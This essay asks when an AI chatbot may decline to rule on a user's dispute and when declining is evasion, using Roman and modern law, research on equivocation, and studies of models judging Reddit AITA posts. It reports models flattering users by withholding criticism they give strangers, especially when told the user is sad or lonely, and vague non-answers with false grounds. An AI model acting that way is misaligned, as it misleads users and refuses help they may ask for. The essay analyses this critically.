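# When an AI may decline to rule on a dispute, and when declining is evasion

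## Ruling, declining and evading

People now bring their quarrels to AI chatbots. A tenant asks whether her landlord may keep the deposit, or a man asks whether his brother cheated him over their mother's house. They want a verdict, a statement of who is right or what each side owes. A chatbot rules on the dispute if it gives a verdict and declines if it openly withholds one. The reason it offers for withholding the verdict is its ground for declining. A reply that avoids the verdict without a valid ground is an evasion, even if it is long and looks like an answer. Judges faced the same problem long before chatbots did, and one of them left an unusually frank account of how he got out of a case.

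### Gellius's oath

In *Noctes Atticae* (translated 1927), the Roman writer Aulus Gellius describes a lawsuit he heard as a young man in the second century CE. The praetors, the magistrates in charge of the courts, had put him on the list of judges for private suits, who were laymen. Gellius had spent his youth on poetry and oratory, so he read what books he could find on the duties of a judge, but they were no help in this case.

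A man was suing to recover money he said he had lent. He had no document or witness, only some thin arguments. But nobody disputed that he was honest and had led a blameless life, or that the defendant was a proven liar with a record of fraud. The defendant's many advocates demanded the usual proof, such as an account book, a sealed deed or the word of a witness. If the claimant had none, they argued, Gellius had to dismiss the claim and convict him of bringing a false one. They said the two men's characters were irrelevant to the case and were a matter for the censors, the magistrates who supervised morals.

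Gellius consulted some friends with long experience at the bar. They were in a hurry and thought the defendant should plainly go free, because the claimant had proved nothing. Gellius could not bring himself to rule that way, so he adjourned the case and went to the philosopher Favorinus. Favorinus told him to believe the claimant, citing Cato the Elder, a statesman who had died some three centuries earlier. According to Cato, when neither documents nor witnesses could settle a matter between two men, earlier generations had asked which was the better man, and had believed the defendant if the two were equally good. Favorinus thought the claimant in this case was clearly the better man.

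He thought it presumptuous, at his age, to condemn a man for his character rather than on the evidence, but he still could not acquit him. So he swore an oath that the matter was not clear to him, which released him from the case. Lawyers still use the oath's Latin phrase, *non liquet* ("it is not clear"), for a judge's declaration that he cannot decide.

Jerue (2020), in *Gellius' Dilemma at Noctes Atticae XIV 2*, thinks that the legal answer was plain and that Gellius knew it when he declined to rule. On this reading, Gellius was stuck between law and ethics, which pointed to different winners. Jerue also accuses Favorinus of distorting what Cato said. Cato, whom Gellius quotes at the end of the chapter, gives the benefit of the doubt to the defendant when the two men are equally good or equally bad. It does not follow that the better man wins when they are unequal, and Jerue points out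 that such a rule would let respectable people take money from disreputable ones without any proof. The logical point is sound, though it would be odd for a judge to compare the two men's characters if the comparison could never help the claimant.

Gellius may have had another motive. Zabłocki (1996), in *Iudex qui iuravit sibi non liquere*, observes that an acquittal would have exposed the honest claimant to a suit for false accusation, and McGinn, in *Communication and the Capability Problem in Roman Law*, allows that scholars have some reason to detect this worry in Gellius. Gellius does not give it as his reason. If it was his reason, then the case was clear enough to him, and he said "not clear" to avoid a result he disliked.

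Still, he said openly that he was not ruling, and under Roman procedure the oath freed a judge from his case. But a judge who simply failed to give judgment risked personal liability, according to *Remedy of prohibition against Roman judges in civil trials*.

### The duty to decide

Modern legal systems mostly don't let judges decline to rule as Gellius did. Rabello (2004), in *Non Liquet*, calls it "practically inconceivable" today that a judge should refuse judgment because of doubt. The best-known statement of the duty to rule is Article 4 of the French Civil Code, which Criminocorpus, an online museum of the history of justice, reproduces from the official 1804 edition in *Code civil* (2024). Under Article 4, a judge may be prosecuted for denial of justice if he refuses to judge "sous prétexte" (on the pretext) that the law is silent, obscure or insufficient. By calling this a pretext,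 the drafters denied that a gap in the law is even a weak reason for declining.

Article 4 concerns doubt about the law, and whether a dispute can lack a right answer altogether is a separate question. Gellius's friends faced doubt about the facts, and they could handle it with the burden of proof, under which the person who makes a claim must prove it or lose. This rule lets courts promise to decide every case, even when they don't know what happened. But a verdict reached this way can settle who wins without settling whether the money ever changed hands, and someone who asks a chatbot "who is right?" may well want to know whether it did.

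An American version of the duty comes from *Cohens v. Virginia* (1821). A court in Norfolk, Virginia, had fined the sellers of lottery tickets a hundred dollars under a state law, and the sellers answered that an act of Congress protected the sale. Virginia argued that the U.S. Supreme Court had no power to review the judgment. Chief Justice John Marshall held that it did, and that the Court had to decide any case properly before it, however doubtful or difficult. He wrote that the Court had "no more right to decline the exercise of jurisdiction which is given" than to seize jurisdiction it had not been given.

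That sentence forbids a court to decline cases that belong to it or to take cases that don't. (Roman law also limited when a judge could rule. A judgment given when the law required an adjournment had no force, and the judge could be liable for it.) The duty to rule therefore depends on the court's office and what that office is for. Earlier in the opinion, Marshall explained why a national court should be able to hear such cases. State courts might not be impartial, since in many states the judges depended on the legislature for their posts and salaries. And if no national court could hear such a case, the national government would have to give way whenever a state defied it, or else use force. Declining is so serious for a court of last resort because no other court can take the case afterward.

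### Possible replies to "who is right?"

Gellius had three options: condemn, acquit or swear. A chatbot has more, and a small quarrel is enough to show them.

Mira and Tom shared a rented flat, and each paid £600 towards the deposit. When they moved out, the landlord kept £300 for a burn in the kitchen worktop and sent the other £900 to Tom. Tom passed on £220 to Mira, after deducting the full £300 for the burn and the £80 she had agreed to pay for cleaning. Mira tells a chatbot all this and asks who is right.

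| Reply | What it might look like |
|---|---|
| Verdict | "Tom is wrong about the burn. He owes you £300." |
| Partial verdict | "Tom was entitled to the £80, because you agreed to it. I can't yet say who should pay for the burn." |
| Conditional verdict | "If Tom burned the worktop, you are right and he owes you £300. If you did, he is right and owes you nothing." |
| Question | "Do you know who burned the worktop?" |
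| Referral | "A mediation service could hear Tom's account as well as yours, and help you settle this." |
| Open refusal | "I won't say who is right, because I have heard only your side." |
| Evasion | "Money can strain any friendship. You both have understandable feelings here, and an honest talk might help." |

Who burned the worktop is a material fact, meaning that a different answer would change the verdict. The partial verdict covers everything that does not depend on it. The conditional verdict also sets out what follows from each answer, so Mira can work out the result herself if she knows what happened. (If a guest of theirs did it, she would need a third branch, perhaps with £150 each.) Asking a question only postpones the verdict. Referral and open refusal are both ways of declining to give one, but a referral also gives her somewhere else to take the dispute.

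The last row of the table contains nothing false, but it would fit a quarrel over a borrowed bicycle equally well, and it doesn't tell Mira whether the chatbot has declined to rule. The other forms of reply can also be evasive. A chatbot might ask how long she and Tom have been friends, which has no bearing on the £300, or send her to a solicitor over the £80 that she concedes. Because the form of a reply doesn't settle whether it is evasive, we need tests based on what the reply does for the person who asked.

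### How a chatbot differs from a court

These chatbots run on language models, which are programs that developers train on a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Further training teaches them to answer questions and follow instructions. They compose replies from patterns learned in training and from whatever is in the conversation. Many chatbots can also search the web, where they may find the rules on deposits but not who put a hot pan on Mira's worktop.

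A chatbot has a weaker duty to decide than a judge, partly because its verdict binds nobody. If a French judge refused to rule on Mira's claim against Tom, that would deny her justice, because she would lose the means of making him pay. A chatbot never had that power, so she loses no claim when it declines and is left roughly where she was. She can also take the dispute to a friend, an advice service, a small claims court or another chatbot. How much this matters depends on whether she has a realistic alternative. In a dispute over £300, a lawyer may cost more than the sum at stake, and no tribunal exists for a quarrel about who behaved badly at a wedding.

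An adviser has no power to bind anyone, so the standard excuse "It is not my place to decide" is much weaker from an adviser than from a judge. A court that rules without jurisdiction takes a power that belongs to someone else. A chatbot that tells Mira she is owed £300 takes nothing from any court, since Tom can ignore it and a judge can later find the opposite. Fear of error is also a weaker reason to decline, because Mira can check a verdict before she relies on it. It still counts, though, because she could forward a bad verdict to Tom immediately and lose a friend.

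Before he came to Cato, Favorinus went through several disputes about how a judge should behave. One was whether a judge may ask about matters that would help a party who has not raised them. Some held that this turned the judge into an advocate. Based on this passage, McGinn suggests that very different styles of judging existed side by side in Rome, with some judges interrupting constantly and others letting the case unfold. A chatbot in a private conversation has much less reason to avoid asking questions. It can ask who burned the worktop and have an answer in seconds, whereas Gellius had to adjourn. If it declines to rule because it lacks facts it never asked for, it has a poor excuse, unless Mira does not know the answer.

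A chatbot usually hears only one side of a dispute, whereas Gellius had both men in front of him, one with a whole team of advocates. Asking Mira questions cannot fully fix this, because the answers also come from her. A verdict would judge Tom's conduct without giving him a chance to speak. This weakens the duty to rule and, unlike the other differences, strengthens the case for holding back. But it doesn't apply equally to every part of the dispute. Mira admits that she agreed to the £80, and because that admission goes against her own interest, the chatbot can rely on it without hearing from Tom.

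### The forum and its five labels

Researchers who study how language models judge quarrels often take their material from r/AmItheAsshole, a community on the discussion site Reddit. A user describes a conflict in the first person, and commenters argue over whether that user was morally at fault. They sum up their view with one of five labels:

- YTA ("You're the Asshole"): the poster is at fault.
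- NTA ("Not the Asshole"): the poster is not at fault, and the blame lies with the other side.
- ESH ("Everyone Sucks Here"): both sides are at fault.
- NAH ("No Assholes Here"): nobody is.
- INFO: the commenter needs more information.

Of these, only INFO withholds a verdict. NAH is a ruling on the merits and can be wrong like any other, even though it can look like a refusal to take sides.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, collected 3,272 posts from the first three months of 2025 and kept the 1,000 on which commenters disagreed most. They had three language models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, choose a label for each post and explain the choice. The models then debated in pairs wherever they differed. Before any debate, GPT-4.1 found the poster not at fault in 79% of cases in one set of pairings and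 85% in the other. The other two models did so in just over half, and Gemini blamed the poster in about a third. Each pair agreed at once on between 53% and 66% of the posts.

The posts have no answer key, so these figures cannot show which model judged best. The researchers also deliberately chose hard cases, and newer models may behave differently. Still, someone dissatisfied with one chatbot's verdict on a contested dispute like these had a fair chance of getting the opposite verdict by trying another. When shown the other side's label and reasons, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in at most 3% of the dilemmas, while Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28% to 41%.

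The forum is an imperfect stand-in for a dispute like Mira's. Its labels assign moral blame, and a person can owe £300 without having behaved badly. They also leave out several replies a chatbot could ordinarily give, such as "if he burned it, he owes you" or "ask a mediator". A model that must pick one of the five labels therefore has to turn a conditional answer into either a flat verdict or INFO.

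## What makes a non-answer evasive

Psychologists have studied how people avoid questions for decades. Most of their research is on politicians, but the leading explanation applies to any awkward conversation.

### How people avoid questions

Janet Bavelas and colleagues argued in *Equivocal Communication* (1990) that people equivocate because of the situation they are in, not because they have a dishonest character. They do it when someone expects a reply and every direct reply would do some harm. For example, a friend who has just given a dull talk asks how it went. "Badly" would hurt her and "very well" would be a lie, so the listener says "You must be glad it's over."

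The group rated messages on whether the content is clear, whether speakers give their own opinion, whether they address the person who asked, and whether they answer the question. A message can do well on some and badly on others. If a chatbot tells Mira that plenty of people would call Tom unfair, the content is clear enough, but the chatbot hasn't given its own opinion.

*How Not to Answer Questions in Political Interviews* (Peter Bull and Kate Mayer, 1993) distinguishes eleven kinds of non-reply, based on television interviews with Margaret Thatcher and Neil Kinnock from the 1987 British election campaign. They include ignoring the question, attacking it, attacking the interviewer, claiming to have answered already, giving half an answer and openly refusing to answer. Since an open refusal isn't always evasive, the list can't be used to identify which non-replies are evasive. For example,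 a minister who says she won't discuss a trial that is still running gives a non-reply without being evasive.

Non-replies are common. Syed and Pedersen (2026), in *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, cite earlier research in which politicians gave clear replies to only 39% to 46% of the questions in televised interviews. Audiences often don't notice when a question goes unanswered.

*The Artful Dodger* (Rogers and Norton, 2011) showed this in four studies. Harvard Magazine's *Todd Rogers studies how people dodge questions without being detected* (2012) describes the basic design. A speaker answered a question about universal healthcare, and the researchers attached the recorded answer to the original question, one about illegal drug use, and one about the war on terror. Separate groups watched the three versions and judged how truthful the speaker was.

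When the question was close enough to the answer, listeners could miss the dodge, and then they didn't think worse of the speaker. Rogers and Norton report in The Jury Expert, a magazine about trials, that listeners did notice when the speaker answered a question about the war on terror by talking about healthcare, and rated him as untrustworthy, dishonest and unlikable. Rogers and Norton think listeners miss subtler dodges because they are busy deciding whether they like and trust a speaker, and assume he is answering the question.

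Listeners also gave better ratings to a speaker who fluently answered a similar question than to one who stumbled through an answer to the actual question. Chatbots are almost always fluent, so readers may well give them the same undeserved credit. But listeners caught more dodges when the question stayed visible during the answer. Mira's question stays on the screen above the reply, so she should be harder to fool than a television viewer, at least if she looks back at it.

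### Sorting evasive replies

Computer scientists have since tried to detect evasion automatically. SemEval is a yearly competition in which teams build programs for language tasks, and its Task 6 in 2026 covered evasive answers in interviews with U.S. presidents. According to *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), the organisers supplied 3,756 pairs of questions and answers from 287 White House transcripts, dated 2006 to 2023. Each answer has one of three levels of clarity, which are divided into nine finer labels. The table illustrates the nine labels with invented replies about Mira's dispute.

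| Clarity | Label | A reply to Mira | Evasion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | "Tom owes you £300." | No |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | "Whoever burns a worktop pays for it, and you saw Tom do it." | No, since the verdict is obvious |
| Ambivalent | General | "Flatmates should share costs fairly." | Yes |
| Ambivalent | Partial | "Tom could keep the £80." | Yes, unless the chatbot explains why it leaves out the burn |
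| Ambivalent | Dodging | "Have you found a new flat yet?" | Yes |
| Ambivalent | Deflection | "The real problem is how landlords treat tenants." | Yes |
| Clear non-reply | Declining to answer | "I won't say who is right." | Yes, unless it adds a ground that holds |
| Clear non-reply | Claims ignorance | "I don't know who burned the worktop." | Not about the burn, if this is true |
| Clear non-reply | Clarification | "Do you mean the £300 or the £80?" | No, if her answer matters |

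The last column shows that a reply's clarity does not determine whether it is evasive, since a clear non-reply can be proper and an ambivalent reply can contain a verdict that any reader would notice.

Most of the difficulty is in classifying ambivalent answers, the middle level. Syed and Pedersen report that 59.2% of answers in the competition's training data were ambivalent, 30.5% were clear replies and 10.3% were clear non-replies. Their program never mistook a clear non-reply for a clear reply in either of two test sets, but it often confused ambivalent answers with clear ones. Human annotators had trouble at the same boundary, and their agreement was 0.65, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The best program in the competition scored 0.89 out of 1 at sorting answers into the three levels, and the average entry scored 0.70. Outright refusals are therefore easy to spot, but an answer that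 drifts away from the question can fool both trained annotators and Rogers and Norton's viewers.

All these schemes sort replies by their content. Evasion can also be defined by motive. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's January 2026 document on how the company wants its chatbot Claude to behave, uses the term "epistemic cowardice" for "giving deliberately vague or noncommittal answers to avoid controversy or to placate people".

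### Four tests

Motive is a natural way to define evasion in people, but it gives Mira little to work with. She can't inspect a chatbot's motives, and people disagree about whether it has any. What she can inspect is the reply and the ground it contains. Whether a reply is evasive turns on its ground, so the job is to say when a ground holds and how much it excuses. Four tests do most of this work:

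- **Openness.** The chatbot makes clear that it is not giving the verdict, and gives its ground.
- **Truth.** The ground is true of this dispute, and it bears on the part of the verdict that the chatbot withholds.
- **Swap.** The ground would still hold if the other person were asking, or if the verdict were one the asker would welcome.
- **Remainder.** The chatbot gives every part of the answer that the ground does not affect.

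A reply that fails any of these tests is at least partly evasive. Each test is harder to apply to awkward cases than it first appears.

A chatbot is open about declining if the user can tell what it left undecided and why. Mira should be able to tell a friend afterwards, "It didn't say who was right, because it doesn't know who burned the worktop." She could say this after a conditional verdict on the burn, even though the chatbot never announces that it is declining to pick a winner, so the test can't require a set phrase. "Money can strain any friendship" would leave her unable to explain either point. After a bare "I won't answer that," she would know that the chatbot had declined but not why.

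The truth test needs its second clause because a reason for declining to rule can be true without justifying the refusal. "I have heard only your side" is true of nearly every dispute that people bring to a chatbot, so if truth were enough, a chatbot could decline to rule on nearly all of them. Hearing only one side is some reason to withhold a verdict on the burn, but not on the £80, since Mira herself says she agreed to pay it.

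The same test is harder to apply when a chatbot is right to withhold a verdict but gives the wrong reason. Suppose it tells Mira that deposit law is too complicated for it to say who should pay for the burn. The real obstacle is that it doesn't know who left a hot pan on the worktop. Although the verdict should have waited anyway, the reply fails because Mira will now spend an evening reading about deposits when she should be asking Tom about the pan. Still, "evasion" is a slightly harsh word for it if the chatbot made an honest mistake.

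A real ground for declining to rule applies no matter who benefits, and the swap test checks for this. Imagine two versions of Mira's message. In one she says that she saw Tom burn the worktop, and in the other she admits that she burned it herself. Her account supports a verdict she would welcome only in the first version. Suppose a chatbot rules in her favour in that version, but in the second says it can't judge after hearing only one side. That ground can't explain the difference, because the chatbot heard only one side both times. The chatbot also has the two cases backwards, because hearing only one side is a better reason for caution when Mira accuses Tom than when she admits something against her own interest.

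That example also shows how a crude swap test goes wrong. A chatbot that ruled on Mira's admission but gave only a conditional verdict on her accusation would be right to treat the two versions differently, because changing who did it also changes how good the evidence is. A fair swap keeps the evidence equal by comparing Mira's admission with an admission from Tom, had he been the one asking, and her accusation with his. Possible harm to the person complained of can also justify a difference. The test can show that a chatbot isn't playing favourites, but not that its reason for declining is a good one. A chatbot that refuses every dispute on the ground that all quarrels have two sides will pass because it treats everybody alike.

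The remainder test catches replies that would otherwise get through. "I can't say who should pay for the burn, because I don't know who caused it." This is open and true, and Tom would hear the same. But it leaves out the partial verdict on the £80 and the conditional verdict on the burn, and the missing fact prevents neither. (An "it depends" that never gets round to what it depends on fails in the same way.)

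The chatbot should address a question its ground for declining leaves open only if the answer would change the amount Mira can claim or what she ought to do next, given what she has said. Without that limit, this test might ask for too much, because a guest could have left the pan there, the burn could be older than the tenancy, or the landlord could have overcharged. If she has mentioned a party, the chatbot should briefly raise the possibility that a guest did it. Otherwise, it can just say "tell me if someone else could have done it".

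### Pretexts

A chatbot can openly decline to rule and still give a pretext as its reason. If Gellius swore that the case was unclear to him in order to spare an honest man a suit for false accusation, he declined openly, but the reason he gave was not his real one, and only he could have known that.

A pretext can also happen to be true. Say a developer has trained a chatbot to stay out of quarrels because quarrels lead to complaints. Mira asks about the burn, and the chatbot declines because it lacks the information to tell who caused it. It then rules on the £80 and, for the rest, explains what follows in either case. Its training may be the real cause of the refusal, but the reply passes all four tests. I can't see what Mira has lost, since the stated reason is good and she gets everything else.

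An AI's reason for declining to rule suggests evasion if the AI gives it when the verdict would be unwelcome but not when it would be welcome. A single reply can't show this pattern. Testing for it means taking many disputes, swapping whether the verdict is welcome or unwelcome, and counting how often the AI gives that reason in each version.

The kind of reason a model gives for declining also matters, because some kinds are much easier for an asker to check. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted refusals by language models into four kinds of rationale. A bare refusal gives no reason. A capacity rationale cites something the model can't do or doesn't know, and a policy rationale cites the rules it works under. In an ethics rationale, the model treats the requested act itself as wrong or harmful.

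A bare refusal to rule on a dispute fails the openness test. Mira can check a capacity rationale, such as "I don't know who burned the worktop", and can often resolve it by supplying the fact. "My guidelines don't let me take sides" is harder to check because she would have to find the guidelines, and even if the rule exists, it might not be a good one. If a company has forbidden the chatbot on its website to discuss tenancy disputes, the policy is a true explanation, but the chatbot should still tell her promptly that she needs to ask elsewhere. If the chatbot gives an ethical rationale, such as that it would be unfair to condemn Tom without hearing his side, she can argue that she only asked about the £80.

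The four categories come from an experiment on harmful requests, not disputes. The researchers sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and got 3,200 responses, of which 77% were refusals. Ethics accounted for 70% of the rationales, bare refusals for 23%, policy for 6% and capacity for 1%. But 92% of GPT-4o's refusals were bare, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its own. An ethical reason makes sense when someone asks for help with a violent crime, but there is nothing wrong with asking who owes whom £300, so we shouldn't expect the same proportions in disputes.

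One part of their method does apply to verdicts. They classified each response by whether the model had done the task, not by what it announced, because models sometimes announced a refusal and then complied, or the reverse. Similarly, a chatbot that tells Mira it can't take sides and then spends three paragraphs explaining why Tom behaved badly has given her a verdict.

### Tact

The other objection is that this account might treat too much as evasion. People often soften hard verdicts, and a good theory wouldn't call every such kindness evasive. Suppose a chatbot says, "I can see why getting £220 back felt like an insult. But you did agree to the £80, so Tom was entitled to keep that." The first sentence doesn't help settle the dispute, but leaving it out wouldn't make the chatbot more honest.

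Tact affects how, and sometimes when, a chatbot gives its verdict. If Mira writes at two in the morning in obvious distress, the chatbot may reasonably ask whether she wants its view of the dispute now or would rather talk first. This postpones the verdict openly, and she can ask for it at any time. But tact can't replace the verdict. However sympathetically the chatbot words it, it should still tell Mira that she was wrong about the £80.

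An answer can be softened by degrees until it no longer contains a verdict, even if nobody meant to remove it. In one post from r/AmItheAsshole, a juror recognised the defendant as someone who had been a jerk to people at college, kept quiet about it, pushed the other jurors during deliberations and was delighted when the man got 18 years. When researchers asked a model to evaluate the narrator's actions, its reply called them highly unethical and possibly illegal. When they sent the post as if the juror were the user, the reply was that it might have been beneficial to disclose the connection. When they also told the model that the user had been feeling sad, the reply was that it was understandable that the juror might feel some satisfaction. The second reply is perhaps still a criticism, though an extremely mild one, but the third is hard to read as criticism at all.

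### Judging a stranger and judging the user

The example comes from *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, August 2026), a study of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what will please them. A single reply rarely shows whether a model is being tactful or withholding its verdict. It helps to know what the model concludes when it is judging someone other than the user, which Li, Menon and colleagues tested.

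The researchers took 200 posts from the forum. First they gave each post to a model as somebody else's story, with a request such as "Please evaluate the narrator's actions", using five wordings and taking the majority verdict. Then they sent the same post on its own, as a message from the user, and collected one reply. GPT-4.1 labelled every response by whether it implied that the poster had acted wrongly. It was told to judge the stance and not the tone, so a gently worded criticism was still supposed to count as a criticism. In a check on 70 pairs of posts and responses, its labels agreed fairly well with those of three human annotators.

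All seven models were easier on users than on strangers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 faulted the stranger in 94% of the posts and then withheld 27.7% of those criticisms from the user, the lowest share of the seven. GPT-5 withheld 40.6%, and Llama 3.3 70B withheld 46.3%, the highest. The reverse was rare. Llama faulted the user in 4.0% of the cases where it had cleared the stranger, and Claude never did. The other models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and the small Qwen-2.5-7B. The tests ran between January and May 2026, and the developers have since released newer models.

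I don't think these numbers measure how often models evade. Besides changing whose conduct was under judgment, the researchers asked for an evaluation in one condition and sent only the post in the other. People write to that forum for a verdict, but a model that receives only the post may take it for a confession or a request for sympathy. The coding is also coarse. GPT-4.1 had only two labels for these posts, so a reply that told the user she had done nothing wrong got the same label as one that avoided the subject, even though the first gives a different verdict and only the second is evasive. Nobody established which verdicts were correct, either. A model that finds fault with 94% of narrators may be too hard on strangers, in which case some of its gentler replies to users were more accurate.

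A second comparison in the same study avoids the first of these problems. The researchers kept the bare post and changed only the information the model received about the user's mood. In one version, they stated in background instructions that the user had been feeling lonely, distressed, angry, sad, content, optimistic or joyful. Loneliness raised the share of withheld criticisms by 12.9 percentage points on average, distress by 10.3 and joy by 7.8. Gemini had the largest increases, between 17.1 and 25.0 points. Claude's share barely changed with the background note, but it rose by 16.0 points when users themselves wrote that they were distressed.

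Whether a juror may hide a grudge doesn't depend on how lonely the poster feels, so a model that drops its criticism because of that loneliness clearly fails the swap test. Somewhat surprisingly, joy has the same effect, though a smaller one. Perhaps any mention of feelings makes these models adopt a supportive tone in which criticism seems out of place.

To see what the models put in place of a judgment, the researchers turned to a different set of posts, 400 unpopular opinions from another Reddit forum. There GPT-4.1 could also record that a reply neither agreed nor disagreed. When the instructions described the user as angry, GPT-4o abandoned its disagreement for no stance at all far more often, by 63.2 points. (It had disagreed with fewer than one post in ten to begin with, so this rests on a few dozen cases.) Reading through such replies, the researchers found four habits:

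- **Selective engagement.** The model replies only to the least contested part of the post. One user complained of hypocrisy between political groups and mentioned hostile comments online, and models answered that online discussions can get heated.
- **Rephrasing.** The model hands the opinion back in other words, with a remark about how complex the issue is. Gemini relied on this most.
- **Display of concern.** The model turns to the user's presumed feelings and validates them. DeepSeek did so most consistently.
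- **Topic-shifting questions.** The model asks something open-ended that leads away from the claim. The researchers noticed this in GPT-5.

Selective engagement is a written version of the artful dodge, in which a speaker answers a similar question instead of the one asked. It is probably the hardest form of evasion to notice, because the reply still seems relevant. Topic-shifting questions are also a concern because they resemble the questions a chatbot should ask when it lacks a material fact. Such a question is evasive if no answer to it could change the verdict.

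The researchers found these habits by reading replies about opinions and did not count how often they occurred. The habits may be more or less common in disputes, but the evasive reply to Mira about money and friendship resembles the replies they read. They also found that replies that took no stance showed the strongest emotional reactions, but that the emotions in these replies matched the user's least. They suggest that the support in such replies may be generic and detached from what the user felt.

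### Asking for a verdict and just telling the story

A non-answer may reflect reluctance or the lack of a clear request. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, March 2026) varied the request and kept the posts the same. It used the same forum and four models: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B. The newest model dates from April 2025.

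The comparison used 1,200 texts, some original posts and some edited versions. Every model received each text in several formats. In the standard format, the model had to choose one of the forum's five labels and then explain its choice. One variant put the explanation before the label, and another moved the instructions into the system message, the background text that a developer writes and the user normally doesn't see. In the free-form variant, the model got only the post. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, then labeled the free-form replies.

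With the post alone, the models gave no verdict in 21.0% of cases. The figure was 0.2% when they had to explain first and 2.0% with the instructions in the system message. Sole blame for the narrator fell from 38.2% in the standard format to 9.2% in free-form replies, which tended towards validation and practical advice. (The 38.2% is not a natural rate. The researchers picked the texts so that GPT-4.1's first verdicts would be spread evenly over four of the labels.)

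The structured formats always let the models choose INFO instead of giving a verdict, but they hardly ever did. Inability is therefore a doubtful explanation when a model gives no verdict in free conversation, since the same model would nearly always give one on the same post if asked for a label. "I can't judge situations like this" would usually fail the truth test. But I wouldn't treat the structured formats as the standard of good behaviour. The posts are one-sided accounts of messy quarrels, and a judge who asks for more information in only one case out of 500 is not being careful. Some of the models may have had good reason to withhold a verdict in free conversation.

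The 21.0% is also probably too high. On a sample of 59 replies, GPT-4.1-mini found no verdict in 40%, while two human annotators found none in 15% to 19%. It seems to have mistaken hedged advice for abstention. The 21.0% can't simply be scaled down to match, because the researchers deliberately included many ambiguous replies in the sample. GPT-4.1-mini's instructions also put open statements that the model won't judge right and wrong in the same category as neutral advice that never mentions a verdict. Only the open statements could pass the openness test, and nobody counted the two separately.

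The evidence for the fall in blame is stronger, because GPT-4.1-mini and the humans agreed well on the simpler question of whether a reply implicates the narrator at all. In the free-form format, 775 answers to that question changed from implicating the narrator to clearing them, and only 100 changed the other way. This fits the pattern Li, Menon and colleagues found, which also held for newer models such as GPT-5.

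Both studies used a language model to label free-form replies, and such labels may be unstable. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models on similar labelling tasks, including deciding whether a political reply hedges or refuses. Repeating the question or making trivial changes to the prompt changed between 2% and 9% of their labels on average. When a challenger claimed that independent reviewers disagreed, however, the models reversed 69.2% of their yes-or-no labels for refusal. The labeller was not challenged in either study of disputes, so the 2% to 9% range is the relevant one, and even that comes from items on which models were likely to be unsure. The labels are therefore probably somewhat noisy, but not enough to produce such a lopsided result.

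Noise also limits what Mira can learn by testing a chatbot. She could open a new conversation, tell the story as Tom would, and see whether the verdict changes. But the models van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested gave a different verdict in roughly 4% to 13% of cases when they judged the same post again. Rewriting a post in the third person, with the events unchanged, changed 27.3% of the verdicts. If the chatbot gives "Tom" a different answer, she should repeat the test a few times, keeping the wording of the two versions as similar as she can, before she concludes that it was sparing her feelings.

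## Jurisdiction, standing and a court's choice not to decide

A chatbot that declines to rule on a quarrel may say that it is the wrong body to decide, or that the person asking has no right to raise it. Courts have rules on both. Jurisdiction is a court's authority to decide a kind of dispute, and standing is a person's right to bring a particular dispute to court. A family court has no jurisdiction over a parking fine, and Mira's sister has no standing to sue Tom for Mira's £300.

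### Jurisdiction

Jurisdiction needs limits because a court can enforce its verdicts. If two courts could rule on who owns a house, one might award it to a brother and the other to his sister, and the bailiffs would have contradictory orders. Limits also let people know where to take a claim, and keep judges from taking over disputes that belong to somebody else.

A chatbot's verdict binds nobody, so most of these reasons don't apply to it. But it should make clear to Mira that its verdict doesn't settle the matter, and if a court can settle it, the chatbot should tell her so along with the verdict.

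Suppose Mira has already sued Tom in a small claims court when she asks a chatbot who is right. The lawsuit is a poor reason for the chatbot to decline. Ministers refuse to comment on a case that is before a court because they speak in public and might influence the trial, but nobody in the courtroom will hear what the chatbot tells Mira. She also needs an opinion more than she did before, since she has to decide whether to settle and what evidence to bring. If Tom has filed a written defence, she can show it to the chatbot. If the court has already ordered her to do something, she has to comply or appeal, even if the chatbot thinks the order is mistaken.

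An employee whose complaint is before her employer's grievance panel can ask a chatbot whether her manager treated her unfairly, just as she could ask a friend. If a panel member asks, the chatbot can justifiably leave the verdict to the panel. The employee and the manager expect a decision from the people who heard them, and nobody agreed to let a chatbot replace those people. The chatbot can still explain the employer's policy, point out a witness whom nobody has questioned, or check whether the reasons in a draft decision support its conclusion. A juror should get less help, because courts tell jurors to decide on the evidence they hear in the courtroom and not to look into the case themselves.

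A passenger might tell an airline's customer-service chatbot that the airline owes her a refund and ask whether she is right. The airline wrote the chatbot's instructions and will have to pay if she wins. The chatbot therefore has good reason not to pose as a neutral judge, under the old legal maxim that nobody should be a judge in their own cause.

This ground is easy to abuse. A chatbot fails the swap test if it tells customers when they are wrong but cites its conflict of interest when they are right. If anything, the conflict justifies the opposite pattern. Mira's admission about the £80 was believable because it went against her own interest, and so is an airline chatbot's statement that "our records show that we charged you twice". A verdict in the airline's favour deserves more suspicion. The chatbot should therefore concede whatever the airline's records and published rules establish,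 say that it works for the airline, and name an outside body that hears complaints.

Companies have a financial reason to forbid their chatbots from assessing customers' claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A company that may be held responsible for what its chatbot tells customers could reasonably impose this restriction, as long as the chatbot is open about it.

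### Standing

The leading American case on standing is *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), which The New Republic describes in a review of *Playing It Safe*, by the law professor Lisa Kloppenberg. Defenders of Wildlife, an environmental group, sued the Department of the Interior for refusing to apply the Endangered Species Act to American government projects abroad. Two members swore that they had a professional interest in seeing animals the projects threatened. The Supreme Court found this too vague because neither had a definite plan to go and see the animals.

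Under *Lujan*, anyone who sues in a federal court must show three things:

- **Injury in fact.** The claimant has suffered a concrete harm of her own, or is about to.
- **Causation.** The harm can fairly be traced to what the defendant did.
- **Redressability.** A judgment in her favour would probably remedy the harm.

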